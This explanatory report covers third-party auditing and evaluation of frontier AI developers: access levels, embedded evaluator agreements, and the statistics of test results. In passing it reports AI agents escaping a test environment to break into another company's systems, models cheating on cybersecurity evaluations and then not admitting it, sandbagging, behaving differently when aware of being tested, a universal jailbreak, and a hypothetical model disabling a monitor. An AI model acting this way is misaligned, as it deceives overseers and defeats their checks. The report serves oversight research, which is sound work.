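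A precisely worded promise can be checked, but it may still be weak, and the company can change it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's current framework as a plan of action that the company can alter at any time, with little that seems likely to bind it. In August 2026, iXBT reported that Anthropic had loosened its threshold for biological weapons, which had covered models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. A reviewer who compares new conduct only with the new text will find no violation. The reviewer would also have to compare the versions and report what the company no longer promises.

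Passing an audit can mean little if the standard leaves out important risks. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" that supplements its main policy. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. If he is right, internal agents could bypass their safeguards every week and Anthropic could still pass a review against the framework.

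Compliance reviews are still useful because they can find broken promises, and whether a company kept a promise is usually easier to settle than whether its model is safe. But a review of procedures should go with tests of the results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a method that examines both, and tried it on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance. They regard process and outcome as complementary but incomplete signals, and do not claim to have shown that a better process causes a better outcome. The two tools are also far simpler than a frontier developer's systems, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the method would work on those systems.

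### When findings expire

A correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their products. Releasing a new model can cause this, but so can adding a tool, relaxing a filter or changing which model handles which users, even if the model's name stays the same.

METR's work shows how quickly a risk assessment can go out of date. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was published in October 2025 and covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By the following March, Anthropic had given METR a new report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. When METR published its pilot on rogue deployments, it expected the risk to grow substantially in the coming months and tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026.

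Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company's operations as often as its rate of change requires. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a separate review. For the fastest changes, such as changes to a product's settings, they want automated monitoring that raises an alert when a system departs from what the auditor approved. Homewood and colleagues suggest compliance reviews every twelve months for companies that want to do more than the minimum. Since a company may revise its framework between reviews, an annual reviewer would also need to establish which version applied when.

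Auditors should also state each finding's validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for it to hold. For the claim about bypasses, the auditor might write that the conclusion holds as long as employees use only the listed models, the agents have the listed permissions, and the monitor covers every session. If the company gave its agents access to a new database, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower status until someone had checked the change. Similarly, an aviation organization that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

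Conditions can also cover future models. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that its conclusion applied to later models within a specified scope. This saves the auditor from starting again after every small update, but somebody has to decide whether a new model falls within the scope. If the developer decides alone, the public is again relying on the developer's judgment.

Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters, but AI auditors also have no agreed definition of a material change, that is, how much more capable a model must become before it needs a new audit. A low threshold would require new audits after trivial updates, while a high one would let many small changes add up unnoticed.

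Another weakness of event-triggered reviews is that somebody has to notice the event. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a setting meant only for employees had turned off the classifiers, and nobody announced the change because nobody knew about it. Automated monitoring might not have helped either. According to iXBT, traffic under that setting reached no monitoring system, and the company could find it only by going back to the raw transcripts. A monitor that searched the logs for suspicious entries would have found nothing wrong, but a simple comparison of the number of conversations on each platform with the number in the logs would have exposed the gap.

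## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Developers mostly decide what outsiders may see, and they can refuse access. An auditor can compare the number of conversations on a platform with the number in the logs only if the company provides both. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had worked with the company before, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Outsiders who are given access may get anything from a chat window to a place to work in the developer's office.

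### Access to the model

With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, as a customer would. This is a poor guide to what the model can do. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the filters on a released product can hide dangerous abilities, and that query limits can leave too few answers for reliable statistics. A developer can instead give evaluators a version without those filters, or a "helpful-only" model that doesn't refuse requests. It can also let them read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a model fails a question about pathogens, the chain of thought may show whether it lacked the knowledge, decided to refuse, or held back on purpose.

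Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. An evaluator might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives the right one-word answer to a dangerous question 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer, and would need about 150 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 2% from a single query. Such rare answers matter because an attacker can also ask 150 times.

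White-box access covers the whole model. The evaluator can examine activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, which may contain signs of something the written reasoning leaves out. The evaluator can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, and use them to search systematically for inputs that defeat a safeguard. Finally, the evaluator can fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. If a model fails a test but passes after a short round of training on related problems, it probably had much of the ability already. Fine-tuning also gives some idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights.

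Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. More time and context should also reduce false positives, where the evaluator overestimates an ability. But even an evaluator with the full weights can't prove that an ability is absent, since a better method might still find it.

### Documents, people and time

An evaluator needs information from the company to learn who uses a model or which safeguards were running at a given time, because the weights don't record either. Training data can show whether the model had already seen the test questions. A full set of internal results can show whether the company published a typical score or its best one. An evaluator can also use a description of the safeguards to work out where to attack them.

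Definitions of white-box access differ. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, include training data and development documents, while Charnock and colleagues treat information separately. An evaluator could therefore have white-box access under the second definition without ever seeing an internal document.

Employees can tell evaluators about things the documents leave out, such as an abandoned test or an ignored warning that the evaluators would not have known to ask about. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. An interview is weaker evidence than a log because the employee may be mistaken or cautious, but it can help the evaluator decide which logs to request.

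Short evaluation periods also limit what outside evaluators can find. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The longest assessments in their survey of practices take more than 20 business days. An evaluator with only a few days can run tests prepared in advance, but has little chance to follow up an odd result or design a new test around it.

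Lack of time can also lower the quality of the analysis, even when evaluators have broad access to records. Three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of humans.

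### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to the three standards in the code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
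| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative |

These levels describe what an evaluator may see. They are separate from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. An evaluator with AL3 access could still do careless work that deserves little confidence.

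The levels would make evaluations easier to compare, because a developer's claim that it gave outsiders access can currently mean anything from a week of chatting to full inspection. Choosing the level is difficult because someone has to judge that a model poses low risk before evaluators get AL1 access to test that judgment. If the developer decides and underestimates the risk, the model gets the shallowest check. A regulator could set the level instead, or evaluators could start with AL2 and move to AL1 only after a clean result.

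### Security

Model weights are among the most valuable files a developer has, and a copy works as well for a thief as for the owner. Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank known as RUSI, after three workshops and consultations that together involved 39 experts. They list seven security risks from giving evaluators access:

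- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities elsewhere
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- compromise of passwords or other credentials
- access that persists after the work has ended

Someone could then turn the stolen or altered model into a weapon, which the framework treats as a possible outcome of the seven risks.

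RUSI's matrix gives each of these risks an indicative severity rating for each of six types of access, which range from sending queries to working with model internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. The ratings are meant to help a developer choose protections that suit the access it gives. For example, an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot directly copy the weights, but may learn ways to bypass the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that someone with access to log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

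The ratings are expert judgments, not measured frequencies. Google supported the project and staff from frontier developers took part, so companies with secrets to protect helped assess the risks. But evaluators also took part, and some of the risks are clearly real. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

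Hurel and colleagues divide the protections into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They build on ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access that their task requires and ending it on a fixed date. Charnock and colleagues describe what this can look like in practice:

- On the technical side, the developer can run the evaluator's white-box tools through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave its servers, and log every file the evaluator opens.
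- Procedures can include screening staff, escorting visitors, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a reading room on the premises.
- Contracts can bind evaluators to confidentiality and set rules for the tests.

These measures take up the developer's staff time, although standard rules would leave less to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage the risks of wider access, because other industries already use similar protections. That seems right for documents and interviews but less certain for model weights, because a leak can't be undone. For weights, the controlled interface therefore matters more than the confidentiality agreement.

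Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests that use secure computation, in which two parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that in one such test, Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. For a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute. That speed is encouraging for tests with a fixed list of questions, but Charnock and colleagues say these tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations.

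Some security measures also make an evaluation less independent and can limit what the evaluator hears. An escort who stops an evaluator from copying files will also see which files interest the evaluator, and an employee with a complaint may keep quiet while the escort is in the room.

### The first embedded evaluators

If evaluators work inside the developer's offices, the company doesn't need to send sensitive material out. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in early 2026 worked this way. In a similar pilot from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring.

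CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review in which two outside researchers could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring system, and OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its working safeguards.

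OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators, METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary can't tell how much is missing. The evaluators accepted these terms for a trial of deep access, which they had not designed to fully inform the public, and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

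By then, the heads of the companies had promised outside evaluators more access. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the advance of AI models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported embedding outsiders.

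But "employee-like" can mean many things, because a company's employees don't all see the same things. A new engineer may have access to one team's code, while a senior risk assessor can question anyone. On September 18, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked for the second kind of access. Its five conditions are, in short:

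1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and doesn't make any payment depend on their findings.
2. The company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, as well as the terms of their access. The company may redact only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit. Evaluators can also speak directly to its board.
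4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. The exceptions cover sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Others worked for METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems and stood to become embedded evaluators, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The letter is thus partly one side's opening position in a negotiation, but most of its conditions follow from what an evaluation needs to be credible.

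OpenAI set out its own position four days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for it to fix findings before publication. Such a delay can be reasonable, because attackers can use a published weakness until someone fixes it. But the delay needs an end date, or the company could postpone an embarrassing report by never finishing the fix.

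### Anthropic and METR

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

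Under the agreement, METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the withheld text. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

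Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The Forum's letter makes an exception for customer data but not for architecture. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, and says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding these details may matter little in an assessment of how the company handles incidents. It could matter more if a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because Anthropic would decide whether METR learned the relevant facts.

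Anthropic also bars other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects, from seeing what the embedded team sees. This reduces the chance of a leak but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the team's reasoning before METR publishes.

Readers may not see the evidence even when evaluators have the right to contest redactions. According to the German version on uncutnews.ch, Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence from METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could at least tell readers that evidence had been redacted, which the evaluators could not do after the summer pilot at OpenAI.

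Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Until it does, the company could block publication of an outside review of one of the gravest risks it claims to control. Anthropic is also working on a partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and talking to Hugging Face.

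### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI connected these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord between AI companies and the US government.

Apollo's access agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed. A team of six is to spend four months examining four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert human control, that strong tests do not draw out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can query intermediate versions of models and see relevant code, training data and the results of training runs, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may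 withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavorable.

The table compares the arrangements with what the Forum's signatories asked for. Many of OpenAI's terms come from the announcements quoted by thezvi.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Staff interviews | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
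| Forum's conditions | Systems, serious incidents and company practices | No minimum | Private talks with relevant staff | Time-limited, for critical interests only | Findings, evidence and terms of access |
| Anthropic with METR | Risks, incidents and practices | Unclear | Staff encouraged to share information | Narrow categories, which METR can contest publicly | Without approval |
| OpenAI pilot with METR and Redwood | Internal monitoring system | Three weeks | Some technical staff | By OpenAI, with no independent disclosure of redactions | Broad summary only |
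| OpenAI with Apollo | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Staff approved by OpenAI | Confidential material, including evidence, but not because it is unfavorable | Two reports, including limits on the work |
| OpenAI with METR | Misbehavior in one large training run; a second assessment under discussion | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Staff approved by OpenAI | Results on internal-only models stay private | Other results |
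| OpenAI with Goodfire | Model internals during training | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Findings as work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI does best on the Forum's second condition, since it chose four organizations with different expertise, whereas Anthropic has given its deepest access to one. OpenAI does worse on access and publication. Goodfire's role also fits poorly with an independent check, because its main audience is the company's own researchers. Thezvi compares it to contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but it gives the public little reason to believe they are safer.

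### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

Most critics welcomed the agreements as research projects but objected to OpenAI presenting them as embedded evaluation. Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment at OpenAI extremely narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged that the assignment covers less than the broad survey of misbehavior METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If so, all four could produce good results even if the company was breaking those commitments.

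A narrow scope can help evaluators, since six people who study four claims for four months may learn more than six who try to cover a whole company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticizes Anthropic's arrangement on these grounds in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that employee-level access brings as many documents as an employee receives, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up. A narrow scope becomes a problem when a company limits the questions and then presents the answers as a judgment on its overall safety.

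Limited access to staff is a more basic problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's researchers may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before talking substantively, so an employee can't use this route to report a problem discreetly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

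Apollo also faces limits on what it can publish from these conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model once disabled a monitor. Apollo can report this if it finds independent proof or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said. Readers would learn that something was missing, but not whether it was serious. Reporting refusals is still better than silence, because a report with many of them would look suspicious.

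Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected, and thezvi quotes them. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, although Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. Thezvi reports that OpenAI said it fired the researchers for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators. The Forum's fourth condition would not address this, because it protects only the evaluators from retaliation.

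OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The field does lack a settled standard, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had already given METR broader access and stronger publication rights, so OpenAI had a workable example to follow. The lack of standards is a better explanation for why a first agreement might be cautious than for why OpenAI had promised something else.

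Longer stays and closer contact would meet many of these objections, but they increase the risk of cultural capture, in which evaluators adopt the assumptions of the people they work beside. An evaluator who eats lunch with the safety team for a year may start to accept its view of which risks are realistic, even without pressure from the company. One who hopes for a job there has a more obvious reason to be lenient. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and Krell notes that banks get larger teams whose members rotate. Rotation brings in people with fresh doubts, but some knowledge of the company is lost. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address money and careers more directly than they address adopted assumptions. Embedded evaluation of AI is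 too new for anyone to know how large the risk of cultural capture is.

The disagreement over scope has continued since the work began. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, in Apollo's view, an embedded assessment can't be credible within such tight limits. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said OpenAI took the assignment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. The agreement lets Apollo say publicly what it could not examine, which may prove to be the most useful term if the four claims remain unresolved.

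## From test results to a conclusion about risk

Once evaluators have access to a model, they still have to judge from its test scores how dangerous it is. The scores show only what one version of the model did on a limited set of tasks, but evaluators have to judge what will happen when millions of people use it.

Two guides from 2026 describe how to produce scores that can support such a judgment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, draws on the company's experience with outside evaluators. OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, but most of the playbook's advice would make dangerous abilities easier to find. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* comes from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, and the network finished it around the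 time of a July meeting in Seoul. It is the network's first guide of this kind, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Running an evaluation

Before an evaluator tests whether an AI agent could break into a company's computer systems, someone has to decide what counts as breaking in, since the agent may be able to steal one employee's password but not take control of every machine. The network wants evaluators to write down a precise definition before they test, including what it leaves out. AISI also passes on advice from the French institute, INESIA, that evaluators should establish which decision the evaluation will inform and which results would change that decision.

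The evaluator also has to know what kind of claim the test is meant to support. OpenAI distinguishes claims about capability (the agent can break in if it has good tools and enough attempts), claims about safeguards (the filters would stop a user who asked for a break-in) and comparisons between models under equal conditions. A test that supports one kind of claim may provide little evidence about the others. For example, if the agent refuses every task, the evaluator learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the agent's capability.

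Even a carefully worded claim can be tested with the wrong measure. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses to discuss suicide. It would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to direct a person in crisis towards help. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

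The network advises evaluators to read the test items where they can, and to check that the items are varied and neither too easy nor too hard. Many public tests are now "saturated", meaning that the best models all score so highly that the results no longer separate them. Public questions may also be in the models' training data. Anthropic adds that people often extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A test made of single questions would not detect this.

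The model then needs a suitable harness, the software that gives an agent tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after an error. A poor harness can hide an ability completely. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant information as a session gets longer. Results also depend on how many tokens (fragments of text) the model may read and write. When AISI raised this budget in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to report such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

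Evaluators use the term elicitation for this effort to bring out a model's real ability. How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model. In a made-up example, an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50. Although the success rate is low, a successful attack costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI suggests that evaluators report this cost where they can measure it.

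Too much tuning causes the opposite error. An evaluator who keeps rewording the instructions until a model does well on 100 tasks may have found wording that suits only those tasks. The network recommends setting aside two to five items for exploration, using 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. It treats these percentages as a rule of thumb, because having enough items in each set matters more.

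Comparisons between models need a more restrained approach. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. It uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch, and it retested models after changing the task set and software. This makes differences between models more meaningful, although a shared harness may not show any model's best performance.

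OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and gives them guidance on elicitation. OpenAI probably knows how to get the most out of its models, but evaluators should also try other methods because attackers won't confine themselves to the developer's. In one test of GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got the model to answer all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. AISI then used Codex to build a harness that repeated the pattern automatically and kept it in place over many turns.

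Scoring is the last stage before interpretation. When answers have no simple right or wrong, evaluators often use another language model as the grader, and the network wants people to check a representative sample of its grades. A grader that checks only whether the agent reached the goal can count exploiting a shortcut as a success. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed such successes.

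AISI found such shortcuts in all five leading models it tested, with 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some models looked up answers online or probed the evaluation software. When AISI asked about the cheating, less than half the time the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong. Their written reasoning often omitted the cheating. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that training affects cheating more than ability does.

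OpenAI and the network describe several problems that can distort a score:

| Problem | Usual effect on measured ability | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The model exploits a shortcut | Too high | Read the transcripts of successful runs |
| The model has seen the answers | Too high | Use private or new tasks |
| The model refuses the tasks | Too low | Count refusals and report them |
| The tasks are broken or unfairly scored | Too low | Read the transcripts of failed runs |
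| The model deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags" | Too low | Vary what the model believes a high score will lead to |

These errors don't reliably cancel out. A model could cheat on the easy tasks and refuse the dangerous ones. Its average score would then look ordinary but be a poor measure of its ability on both kinds of task.

Both guides largely stop here. The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, test safeguards, or test how models tend to behave. OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, which roughly means a model acting against its developer's intentions. An evaluator who looks for such behavior and finds none still has to work out how much that result shows about risk.

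### What a clean result shows

Suppose the evaluator gives an agent 1,000 office tasks and finds that it never attacks a system outside its assignment. The failure rate in the test is zero, but the true rate could be higher, because rare failures might not occur in 1,000 attempts.

If the agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, it will pass all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

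*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, a result with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For large *n*, the formula is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. Over ten million uses, a failure rate of 0.3% would produce 30,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the test alone can't rule out 30,000. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million clean tests. Long agent tasks make even 1,000 runs expensive. If one of the models in AISI's cheating study had completed its 475 runs without cheating, the bound on its cheating rate would still have been about 0.6%.

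Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on the harm. A company might tolerate 30,000 rude replies, but not 30,000 attacks on other people's computers. If a failure could cause a catastrophe, even one is too many, and no realistic number of behavioral tests can establish a rate that low. The developer also needs other arguments, for example that the model lacks the ability to do the damage, or that monitors would catch a failure in time. Monitors that caught 99% of the 30,000 failures would still miss 300.

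The bound also depends on several assumptions, and in practice most of them are doubtful:

- The tests have to be independent. If the 1,000 tasks are really 50 scenarios in 20 wordings each, and the agent fails either in every wording of a scenario or in none, the evaluator has only 50 independent tests. The bound rises to about 6%.
- The grader has to notice failures. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%.
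- The tasks have to be a fair sample of real use. Customers will give the agent jobs that no evaluator thought of, attackers will look for the inputs that fail, and the formula has nothing to say about either.
- The developer must not have trained or adjusted the model on the same tasks. If it fixes each failure and repeats the test until the result is clean, the result mainly shows that the fixes worked on those tasks.

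A clean result is still useful because it can rule out a failure rate of 5% or 10%, and 1,000 varied tests rule out much lower rates than ten tests do.

### When the model recognizes the test

The formula also assumes that the agent behaves the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, undermines this assumption. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

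If the same percentage applied to the 1,000 office tasks, and tests gave no information when the model suspected it was being tested, only 40 informative tests would remain. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%, which means up to about 720,000 failures in ten million uses.

This calculation is deliberately harsh because it treats all 960 suspected tests as worthless. A model may suspect a test and still behave as usual, just as a shop assistant may serve a suspected mystery shopper like any other customer. The calculation also assumes that the other 40 tests are independent and representative, and that the model did not recognize them. The network warns that a model may be aware of a test without stating it, so the model may have recognized some of the 40 as well.

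A better basis for the calculation would be how often awareness affects what a model does. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses such a figure from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts from its automated behavioral audits, using tools for reading the model's internals. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

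| Tests treated as uninformative | Tests remaining out of 1,000 | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 43% | 570 | 0.52% | 52,000 |
| 96% | 40 | 7.2% | 720,000 |

The bound therefore depends heavily on how much suspicion matters. Neither percentage comes from a test like the invented office-task one, so the table only illustrates the range. Cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior. A choice shaped by awareness could be better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made, so a reader who knows only the 43% can't tell whether to correct the result up or down.

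Telling a model that it is being tested can change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) used a test environment that offers the model an obvious way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. In that environment, a test that Fable 5.2 recognized as a test would have understated its cheating by a factor of about five. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and a single artificial environment can't establish a general correction for test results.

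OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite pattern in models with high rates of "metagaming", which here means reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's interpretation of the test's purpose helps explain the gap. For instance, a model might treat a warning as part of the puzzle if it interprets the exercise as a test of hacking skill.

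Models that did better in OpenAI's tests still tended to do better in real use. If this holds more widely, evaluation awareness distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts estimates of how often each one fails. A developer could then reasonably claim that a new model is safer than its predecessor, but would have weaker grounds for claiming how often either will fail.

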